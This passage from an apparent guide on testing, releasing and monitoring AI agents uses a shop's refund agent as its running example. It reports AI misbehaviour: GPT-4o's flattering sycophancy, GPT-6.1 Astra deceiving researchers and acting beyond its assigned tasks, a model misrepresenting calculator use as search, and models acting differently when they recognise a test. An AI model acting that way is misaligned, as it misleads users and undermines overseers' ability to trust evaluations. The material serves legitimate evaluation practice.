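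Internal use can expose failures that offline tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to work on hard problems for long periods. Employees with limited access saw new kinds of failure that existing tests had not caught. The persistence that helped the model with difficult mathematics had also given it more chances to take actions that users didn't want. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests. It later restored limited access (Tarre, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, 2026).

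Employees are unusual users, though. Maiorano (2026), in *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, notes that developers who know how a system should behave rarely test it the way a confused customer would. A clerk playing a customer will probably give the order number and describe the fault clearly. The shop could also ask warehouse staff, who don't know the refund policy, to try the agent.

### Where shadow runs break down

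A shadow run works well when each output is independent of the others. If a shop's model only sorts messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints, the new version can sort every real message, and the shop can compare its labels with the old version's.

The refund agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones. Suppose a customer with two orders asks for a refund on "my order". The old version opens the order for a kettle, while the new version asks which order the customer means. The customer sees only the old version's reply, so nobody answers the new version's question. The shop can judge whether asking was a good decision, but it can't tell how the conversation would have ended.

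The harness also can't make real payments, so if the new version requests a $40 refund, the harness has to return a substitute response. An error would make the agent act differently than it would have after a real refund, and an invented confirmation would hide problems such as a timeout. If the old version has already paid the refund, the new one may find it in the records and refuse a valid request.

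Suppose conversations have six steps, and the new version departs from the old one 10% of the time at each step. Then only 0.9⁶, or about 53%, of conversations stay comparable to the end. The shop most needs to understand the other 47%, where the versions behave differently.

Gretz and colleagues measured how far agents' sessions drift when they repeat a task. At the 95th percentile, live reruns took in up to 4.98 times as much text as the original sessions, while replays, which reissued the recorded requests without running external tools, took in at most 1.18 times as much. Replays are therefore good for testing whether the computers can handle the load, but because they stay close to the original session, they are less useful for finding out what a new version would do differently.

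A team can instead simulate everything after the point where the versions diverge. AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) summarises a method in which OpenAI gives a new model past conversations, with privacy protections, and looks for unwanted behaviour. For coding agents, OpenAI simulates the tool calls instead of running them on live systems. OpenAI says the method improved its risk estimates and exposed one form of cheating before release. The result still depends on how realistic the simulated tools are. The shop could judge the refund agent's first decision in a shadow run, then use a simulated customer to finish the conversation.

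### Widening the agent's permissions

The shop can also limit what a new version may do, separately from how many customers it serves:

| Permission | What the refund agent does | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Looks up the order and drafts a decision | Whether the draft matches a clerk's decision |
| Act with approval | Requests a refund, which goes through once a clerk approves it | How the agent handles real payments and customers' replies |
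| Act alone | Pays refunds up to its limit | How it performs when nobody corrects it |

Lonkar suggests splitting the traffic may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. An agent that changes records or starts outside processes may need a shadow run or a person's approval first. A canary can also limit the tools, the kinds of data, the number of tool calls or the budget. Letting the new version handle 5% of the shop's requests without approval could do more harm than letting it handle all of them with approval.

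An agent's good record while a clerk approves its proposals doesn't show how it would do alone, because the clerk corrects its mistakes before they take effect. Clerks may also start approving proposals without reading them, especially if nearly all are correct. The shop can check whether clerks are reading the proposals by adding 20 wrong ones to a week's queue, with the payments blocked, and counting how many the clerk rejects.

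The agent can also start acting alone gradually. It might pay refunds of up to $20 alone at first, then $50, then $100, while a clerk approves larger ones. Each increase is a new release, even if the model and instructions stay the same, because the same mistake can now cost more.

Lonkar recommends sorting changes by risk before testing them. A change of wording might need only a short canary release, while a change to payments or access to sensitive data would need a longer one and a manager's approval. Setting the category in advance stops a team from reclassifying a payment change as minor after a good test result.

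AI developers restrict access in similar ways when they release models. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before it gave subscribers and outside developers access, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to keep the strongest cybersecurity capabilities for a small group of trusted testers.

### Promote, hold or roll back

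Maiorano describes a release rule for a company's chat agent, which answers questions and carries out tasks. The first layer of tests asks a fixed bank of questions, the second asks follow-up questions that change the subject, and the third uses simulated customers with goals. Each layer leads to one of three decisions:

- Promote: the version meets every threshold in that layer.
- Hold: it misses at least one threshold but passes at least 60% of the cases.
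- Roll back: it passes fewer than 60%.

A single "roll back" result blocks the release. If all three layers return "promote", the version goes ahead, and a person decides in all other cases. In practice, the company's pipeline applies only the first layer automatically, and people consider the results of the other two.

The layers often gave different results. The question bank led to a hold in 29 of 83 runs and never to a rollback. The main set of simulated customers, used in 21 runs, led to one promotion, 13 holds and seven rollbacks. Testing only the agent's first answer would have missed one kind of failure, in which the agent correctly named the highest-scoring option but only pointed to the settings panel when the customer asked it to apply that option.

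The only version promoted passed 70% of 108 simulated conversations, the minimum required, and one more failure would have put it on hold. The nine runs that day had pass rates from 57% to 70%. If an unchanged agent had a 63% chance of passing each conversation, the pass rates from nine runs would typically span about 14 percentage points, so chance could explain the whole range. A team that keeps rerunning a test until the result is "promote" will eventually release a version that hasn't improved.

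Maiorano explains some thresholds better than others. The 80% minimum for the question bank is 12 to 15 points below the agent's usual score of about 92–95%. The 30% limit on simulated customers who give up was meant to improve on the first run's 37%. The 70% minimum reflects a judgement that whole conversations are harder than single questions. Maiorano doesn't give a basis for the 60% minimum.

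Fixed thresholds like these can let a much worse version through. An agent that usually scores 93% could fall to 81% and still meet the 80% minimum. Fixed thresholds also don't transfer to other jobs. By the shop's earlier estimates, a refund agent that failed on 40% of real requests would lose it an average of $21.60 per request. The shop should set its minimum from its own costs and also require the new version to do about as well as the current one. The food-delivery agent CARE-31B had to meet a relative requirement like this.

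A relative rule isn't enough by itself either, because a new version can beat the old one and still miss the target. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system sold by the software company FlowX.AI. A new version must beat the old one on a fixed set of cases, with a difference that is statistically significant at the conventional 5% level, and its cost must be acceptable. It then serves a small share of live traffic, for example about 10%, and the system withdraws it automatically if its results get worse. In the paper's invented insurance example, the new version raises correct answers from 72% to 88% and moves on to live traffic, although the company's target is 90%.

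Wu and Xu propose routing only the affected kinds of request to a safer configuration, as an option between holding a version back and releasing it everywhere. If the new refund agent did better on everything except gift cards, the shop could release it and keep sending gift-card requests to the old version or a clerk.

### Freeze, audit, then canary

Lonkar's scheme has two main phases, an audit and a canary. It works like this:

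1. The team freezes the new version, so that nobody can adjust it during testing.
2. Both versions attempt fresh tasks that played no part in building the new one.
3. The new version must improve at least one chosen measure by a set margin, and no protected measure may fall by more than another set margin.
4. It must also pass fixed checks, such as limits on tools, data access and spending.
5. It then enters a canary with limits and stop conditions that the team wrote down beforehand.
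6. If it meets all the conditions, it becomes the standard version. Otherwise, the team restores the old one.

If a developer fixes a prompt during the canary, customers are no longer using the version that passed the audit, so the fixed version has to start again as a new candidate.

On the protected measures, each version is compared with a fixed reference version instead of the previous one. Otherwise, small losses could build up. If each release is allowed to be one point worse than the one before, ten releases could lose ten points without breaking the rule.

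The audit also corrects for a grader that is too generous to the new version. On a separate sample, the team compares the usual grader with a more trustworthy one, such as experts who don't know which version they are grading. The new version passes only if this lower bound clears the margin:

lower bound = measured improvement − sampling margin − upper estimate of the grader's excess

Lonkar tested the formula in a simulation with no real agents. Harmful versions lowered performance by 10 points, but the grader overstated the change by 25, so they looked 15 points better. The uncorrected rule accepted at least one harmful version in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns, while the corrected rule accepted none. But the corrected rule accepted a harmful version in every campaign when the sample used to check the grader didn't represent the audit tasks and understated the grader's error.

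The correction can be expensive. To confirm an improvement 10 points above the required margin, Lonkar's worst-case formula requires 84,564 tasks for each measure, most of them to check the grader. Running both versions on that many tasks could cost the shop about $51,000 per measure at 30 cents a run, before paying any experts. With smaller samples of 5,000 tasks each, the rule accepted only 53–76% of good versions.

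The simulation supports the case for checking the grader, but it doesn't validate any threshold. Lonkar allowed a 20-point fall in the protected measure, which would be far too much for refunds, and let each company set the canary's limits. The shop can run the steps in the same order but use cheaper tests, such as the paired comparison of about 600 tasks that can detect a 3-point fall.

### A canary for the refund agent

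Suppose the shop receives 1,000 requests a day. The current agent fails on 3% of them, and 0.2% end in a severe failure that the tools' code can't block, such as telling a customer that a kettle with a damaged cord is safe to use.

On the first day, the new version handles 100 requests, and a clerk checks every result before closing time. The shop assigns customers to versions at random and keeps each customer on the same version, so that nobody gets two different answers to one complaint. The shop stops the new version at its eighth failure. The chance of eight failures in 100 requests is about 1% if the new version still fails on 3% of requests, and 79% if it fails on 10%.

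If the new version passes, the shop gives each version half of the traffic, or 500 requests a day. These are the numbers needed to detect a change with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Change | Requests per version | Time at 500 a day |
|---|---|---|
| All failures rise from 3% to 6% | about 750 | 1.5 days |
| Severe failures rise from 0.2% to 2% | about 520 | 1 day |
| Severe failures rise from 0.2% to 0.4% | about 11,700 | over 3 weeks |

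The canary can quickly catch a version that has gone badly wrong, but a doubling of severe failures takes more than three weeks to confirm. By then, the new version would have caused about 47 severe failures, 23 more than the old one would have. A smaller canary exposes fewer customers each day but takes longer. With 10% of the traffic, the shop would need nearly 12 weeks to collect the required 8,200 or so requests to the new version.

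After a severe failure, the shop could pause the canary, read the transcript, and withdraw the new version if the recent change caused the failure. Stopping for good at the first severe failure would often reject a version no worse than the old one, because such a version has a 63% chance of at least one severe failure in 500 requests. A day without a severe failure is also weak evidence that the new version is no worse, because a version with a severe failure rate of 0.4% would still have a 13% chance of such a day. If the agent ever pays a stranger's card, the shop should stop it at once, because the block in the payment tool has failed.

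Rare harms are easier to find offline, where the shop can choose the requests. Suppose all the severe failures come from complaints about dangerous goods, which make up 2% of requests. An overall severe failure rate of 0.2% is then 10% among those complaints, and if it doubles, 20%. The shop can detect that increase with about 200 varied test tasks per version, which it can run in an afternoon without putting anyone at risk.

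Permissions can then limit the remaining failures. The shop could have a clerk approve every reply about dangerous goods, which would cost $10 a day for 20 replies at 50 cents each. If the clerk catches nine errors in ten, the rate of severe failures falls from 0.2% to 0.02%. Even if the agent made severe errors twice as often, the rate would be 0.04%.

Lonkar notes that withdrawing a version and restoring the old settings can't reverse actions the agent has already taken outside its own system, and that the new version may have changed the agent's stored memory in ways the old one can't read. The shop should practise switching back before the canary starts, keep a copy of the old memory, and decide who will contact customers who received a wrong refund or a false reply.

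### GPT-4o: good metrics and uneasy testers

An update can pass several release gates and still be a mistake to release, as OpenAI's GPT-4o update showed in April 2025. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Although this was an update to a chatbot, developers of agents face the same kind of release decision.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested an update before releasing it. OpenAI tested the update offline, had experts talk to it, ran safety tests and tried it with a small number of users. The offline results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It released the update because it gave the offline and user results more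 weight than the testers' impressions.

A larger trial with the same measures might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong decision. People often like to hear that they are right, so a model can get higher approval ratings because it agrees too readily. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update, which it thinks probably strengthened this tendency. Each part of the update had looked beneficial when tested separately.

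The release itself moved quickly:

| Date in April 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 | Began the release |
| Friday 25 | Completed it |
| Sunday 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the model's instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company recognised the problem within three days of starting the release, but by then it had given the update to everyone. If it had limited the release to a small share of users over the weekend while it investigated the testers' doubts, far fewer people would have received the bad advice.

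OpenAI has since said it will block a release over behaviour such as deception or unreliability, even when the evidence is an expert's impression and user trials look good. It also planned an early test for users who want to give direct feedback, and new tests for sycophancy.

Letting any doubt block a release could also delay many good versions. The shop could instead hold the release briefly while it tests the concern. If a clerk thinks the new refund agent sounds too eager to please, the shop can take two days to write 50 tasks in which customers push for refunds they aren't due, then run both the old and new versions on them.

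### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

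OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help. But in internal testing the model ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions outside its assigned tasks, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). If ability and conduct had been averaged into a single score, a gain in ability could have masked those failures.

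The decision also reflects a change in OpenAI's release gates. In its account of the GPT-4o release, OpenAI said it had used deception tests mostly to track progress, not to block a launch. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse and misalignment after release.

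OpenAI may have had reasons beyond the test results for stopping GPT-6.1 Astra. The Associated Press article *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider industry push to slow the development of autonomous systems until safety measures catch up.

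## Watching the agent after release

Once the new refund agent handles all 1,000 requests a day, the shop no longer has an old version running beside it for comparison. It also doesn't have a right answer written down for each request, as the testers did for the suite. So the shop has to estimate from its records how often the agent fails.

### What to record

For each request, the shop should save the transcript, the resulting order and payment records, and the versions of the model, instructions, tools and returns policy in use. If complaints jump on a Tuesday, the version records show what changed on Monday. The shop can then watch six things:

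| What to watch | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes in the payment records | Duplicate payments, or refunds above the limit | A valid-looking refund for the wrong item |
| Tool errors | A broken connection or a renamed field | A lookup that works but opens the wrong order |
| Handovers | Requests the agent can't handle | An agent that guesses when it should hand over |
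| Cost, time and number of calls | Loops and repeated work | Quick wrong answers |
| Complaints | Failures that customers notice | Customers who were paid too much, or who gave up |
| A random sample of transcripts, read by people | Failures nobody thought to look for | Rare failures |

Complaints are a particularly uneven source. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, leans towards severe problems and rarely explains what went wrong.

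The usual software measures, such as error rates, response times and uptime, show that a system responded, but not whether the response was right. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) reports that 53% of verifiable public incidents were silent, and recommends also watching the distribution of output properties such as length and similarity to earlier outputs. The shop could track the share of claims the agent approves for each return reason. If it approved 70% of cracked-item claims in May and 90% in June, someone should read some of those transcripts, even if no tool reported an error.

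### Why flagged runs are not enough

A clerk with an hour to spare will naturally read the runs that were flagged, but reading only those runs underestimates the failure rate if any of the others failed. Suppose 50 of the day's 1,000 runs are flagged for a tool error, a complaint or some other reason, and 12 of them are failures. If 18 of the 950 unflagged runs are also failures, the true failure rate is 3%, but the clerk will find only 12 failures and estimate it at 1.2%.

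Flagged failures can become less frequent even as the agent gets worse. For example, the old version might ask customers which order they mean and sometimes get stuck, while the new version guesses. Flagged failures might then fall by two-thirds, from 12 to 4, while silent ones rise from 18 to 40, which would raise total failures from 30 to 44.

The shop can correct for this by also reading 30 randomly chosen unflagged runs a day. One day's sample has a 56% chance of containing no failures, but a week's 210 runs should contain about four. The estimated failure rate is then:

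0.012 + 0.95 × 4/210 = 3.0%

Four failures in 210 are compatible with a silent failure rate from about 0.7% to 4.8%, so the weekly sample is better for finding new kinds of failure than for measuring small changes in that rate.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 silent incidents in a personal-assistant agent that had been running since March 2026. They went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. Most of the system's 4,286 unit tests and 827 other checks did not detect the failures, and a person reading the output as a user found about 70% of them. In one incident, a logging mistake put error messages where the agent expected news. The model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" that never happened, and the system sent it out as a routine digest.

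The study covers one system with one operator and leaves out anything the tests caught early, so the 70% figure doesn't show that tests are useless. Wu's remedy is to read the output for 30 minutes a week without touching the code, and this continued to find more than the automatic checks did.

A model can read far more transcripts than a clerk, and the food-delivery service Keeta uses one to screen its agent's conversations around the clock. But the model's work needs checking too. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), the follow-up to Wu's study, automated the human reader's work and recorded ten silent failures by the automated reader during development, including two confident false accusations. The shop could let a model choose suspicious runs, as long as a person still reads the random sample.

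Alarms can also fail silently. Wu discovered that 67 of the system's checks had run no code for months but passed every time. The fault became apparent when someone deliberately broke the system to test a new check and the check still passed. The shop could put a duplicate refund in a test account once a month and see whether the alarm reaches the clerk.

### From a live failure to a regression task

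When the clerk finds a wrong refund, the shop should first correct the mistake for the customer, then turn the case into a test task, using the order record, policy and date as they stood when the request arrived. The shop should add the task to its regression suite once it has fixed the cause and the agent passes consistently.

Adding regression checks after incidents mainly prevents repeats. Wu reviewed 15 incidents and found that the checks already in place would not have fully prevented any of them, while the checks added afterwards would largely block the same kind of failure in 13. In 12 of the 15, the cause was something no existing check covered. A growing regression suite therefore doesn't reduce the need to read transcripts.

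### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model:

| Change | Released | Reversed or fixed | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
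| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the instructions | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first change lowered the default effort from high to medium, because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks, which the company considered a good trade. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and after more complaints the company reversed the change. In this case the tests had detected the loss, but Anthropic had misjudged how much users would mind it.

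The second change was meant to save money and time when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, then go back to keeping the full history. Because of a bug, it deleted earlier reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working but increasingly lost track of why it had made its choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also made requests more expensive to process, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner.

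This bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and internal use. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only on Anthropic's internal systems, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week. When Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code, Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the related code repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not.

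The third change was an instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in the final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic released it with Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy, after several weeks of internal testing showed no decline on the evaluations it had chosen. During the investigation, the company removed lines from the model's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit.

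The 3% figure comes from one evaluation, so the product as a whole may have declined by more or less. The case still shows why an evaluation suite needs to be both broad and large. The original evaluations may not have included the kind of work that got worse, and even with the right tasks, detecting a 3-point fall from 90% takes about 600 paired tasks.

Because the changes affected different users at different times, together they looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an outside audit of 6,852 session files by Stella Laurenzo, who found that the agent had shifted from researching before it edited towards editing straight away. Anthropic's report doesn't confirm every claim in the audit,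 but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found.

Anthropic has since changed its process:

- More employees will use exactly the version that the public gets.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of evaluations for each model, with tests of what each line does.
- Instructions written for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the agent less intelligent will have a waiting period, more evaluations and a gradual release.

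The idle-session bug also shows why the shop should break down its live results by customer group. Suppose 5% of customers reply after a long pause, and a similar bug cuts the agent's success with them from 90% to 60%. Overall success falls by only 1.5 points, and detecting that drop takes about 6,700 requests before the change and another 6,700 after. Among the customers who paused, about 30 before and 30 after would be enough, and the shop receives that many in a day. However, the shop has to think of looking at pauses, and the more groups it compares, the more false alarms it will get.

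### Drift when the shop changes nothing

Claude Code's users saw their agent change even though they hadn't modified it. The same can happen to the shop's agent, because other people control its model, its tools and the requests it receives. Rerunning the regression suite every week helps to separate these causes. At 30 cents a trial, running each of the suite's 30 tasks five times costs at most $45 a week.

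| What changed | Example | Weekly rerun | Live records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The provider updates the model behind the same name | Pass rate may fall | Several measures shift on one date |
| Tool | The order system returns the dispatch date where it used to return the delivery date | No change if the suite uses a copy of the old tool | More refusals near the 30-day limit |
| Customers | In January, people return gifts that someone else ordered | No change | More failed identity checks and handovers |
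| Policy | The shop's managers cut the return period to 14 days but nobody updates the agent | No change | Clerks keep reversing the agent's decisions |

A steady score on the suite therefore doesn't rule out drift, because three of these four changes wouldn't affect the score until the shop updated its tasks. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, refreshes its internal suite every few months for this reason (Jain, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*).

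The old monitoring figures are also a poor guide to what is normal after the model changes. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent when its model changes, then testing it again and collecting a new baseline before it returns to work. This would be hard for a shop that had to pass 1,000 requests a day to clerks in the meantime. If the provider offers a dated version of the model that stays fixed, the shop can use it and choose when to change, until the provider retires that version.

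### Switching models

Providers retire models often. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), from a company with more than a dozen products that use language models, puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studies how developers cope, using public code changes on GitHub that moved away from retired OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models.

An estimated 82% of these changes came after the shutdown date. Reviewers classed 40% of a sample of the late changes as repairs to something in use, and 45% as planned changes that mentioned no breakage. Longer notice seems to help. Anthropic gave 60 to 114 days' notice, and about 89% of moves away from its models were late, compared with 13% for an OpenAI interface with a year's notice. Replacing that interface meant rewriting code, which may also have encouraged people to plan ahead.

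Kim found several ways in which applications broke:

- The old model's name returned an error, and the feature stopped.
- The application hid the error. This happened in about 8% of the genuine moves that reviewers checked. One program for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time.
- The new model rejected a setting that the old one had accepted, so changing the name wasn't enough.

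Agents took more work than simpler applications, with a median of 63 added lines of code compared with 6. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or regression suite. Some developers may have run tests without saying so, but many probably changed the name without testing the result.

For the refund agent, a safer switch could go like this:

1. Start when the provider announces the retirement, and rerun the current agent to get an up-to-date baseline.
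2. Run the new model with the old instructions to find rejected settings and broken tool calls.
3. Adapt the instructions using the development tasks. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* points out that a prompt written for one model can make another look worse than it is.
4. Compare the two agents on held-out tasks, each with its own best instructions.
5. Test the new model on a copy of the agent's stored memory. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) advises rebuilding the search index completely and keeping the original history, so that the agent's notes can be recreated if the new model can't use them.
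6. Recheck the confidence levels at which the agent hands over, and collect new baselines for the alarms.
7. Release the new agent in stages, like any other version.

The shop can withdraw a canary only while the old model is still available. Confirming a doubling of severe failures took more than three weeks in the earlier example, so 60 days' notice leaves about five weeks for everything else. Anthropic says teams with evaluations can upgrade in days, while those without them face weeks of testing.

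### How well tests predict live results

Some developers have published their forecasts alongside what happened after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how well the company forecast unwanted behaviour by replaying past conversations with a new model, the method mentioned earlier. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues give the details in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They tracked 20 kinds of behaviour, such as lying about tools, and counted them with the same graders before and after release.

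The forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a predicted 10 cases in 100,000 might turn out to be 15 or 7. When the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. Tests built from deliberately difficult prompts got 7 of the 13 right.

But assuming that the rates would not change did about as well overall. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts beat that assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, and on 8 of the 11 whose rates changed substantially. The worst forecast was for a trick in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator and presented this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual figure was 35.2, 21 times as many. They mainly blame differences between the simulated and live environments, and estimate that a perfect simulation would have reduced their largest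 error to a factor of about 2.5.

These were single chat replies, and an agent's tools are harder to simulate. OpenAI uses a model to simulate the tools its coding agents call. When it gave that model access to the code, a database of earlier tool calls and some live data, a model comparing the simulated runs with real ones could barely tell them apart. The method still can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages.

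Forecasting how often an agent satisfies its users is a different problem. Zhou and colleagues also asked their 451 participants, who played customers in *τ-bench*, whether the agent had succeeded. The participants said yes in about 71% of the conversations that failed the automatic grader and about 67% of those that passed, so the grader's results barely predicted their answers. Some of the disagreement comes from faulty tasks, and a customer may also be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. The shop therefore needs both the grader's results and its customers' ratings.

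Other comparisons are more encouraging. *A/B Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes business strategies, which a company then tests in live experiments. A model scored the proposals, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the live results, which accounts for about 45% of the variation. Its scores for correctness alone had a correlation of 0.74. These scores are useful for choosing which ideas to try, but they rate an agent's advice and are only weak evidence of how reliably an agent acts.

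Jain reports that Cursor's suite, built from its engineers' real sessions, produces model rankings closer to those from its live measures than public benchmarks do. The live measures still catch regressions in which the output satisfies a grader but doesn't work well for a developer.

The shop can check how well its tests predict live results by writing down, before each release, the failure and handover rates it expects, weighted by the mix of real requests. After a month, it can compare them with the rates in the live sample, using the same graders. Commey recommends running the same checks offline and in production and investigating when the results differ. If the tests predict wrong refunds on 2% of requests and the live figure is 5%, likely causes include simulated customers who are too helpful, a change in the mix of requests, and live tools that behave differently from the test copies.

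### Agents that recognise a test

A gap can also arise because the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), a study with co-authors from the UK AI Security Institute, asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the commercial models the newest in each family did best.

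Realistic material makes tests much harder for a model to spot. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated conversations and nearly all conversations from traditional evaluations.

A model that can spot a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether suspecting a test changes behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), which tested models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was unsafe in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous episodes. The suspicion may not have caused the difference, because an obvious hazard could make a scene look like a test and also be easier to avoid. In one episode, a model wrote that it was in a simulated test and that the correct response might be to refuse. It then reasoned that the instruction was explicit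 and the test probably called for the action, and went ahead.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises other experiments. In some, changing a model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another, adding or removing statements such as "this is a test" from the reasoning of open models had little or no effect on their answers. A model can also recognise a test without writing that it has, so the absence of such a remark from a transcript is only weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

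This uncertainty has already affected formal assessments. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned being tested in about 9% of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model because the model appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated. It is also dangerous for a model to mistake a real situation for a test, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it decided for invalid reasons that its targets were part of a simulation.

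A refund agent is probably less likely than most agents to behave differently in a test, but a customer called Test User with order number 12345 makes the test obvious. The shop can use realistic names, dates and order histories instead. To check for a difference directly, it could rebuild 200 recent live requests in the test environment, run the same version of the agent on each several times, and compare the agent's decisions with the ones it made for customers. If the agent checks identities in 99% of the test runs but only 90% of the live ones, the shop should rely on the live figure until it finds the reason for the gap.
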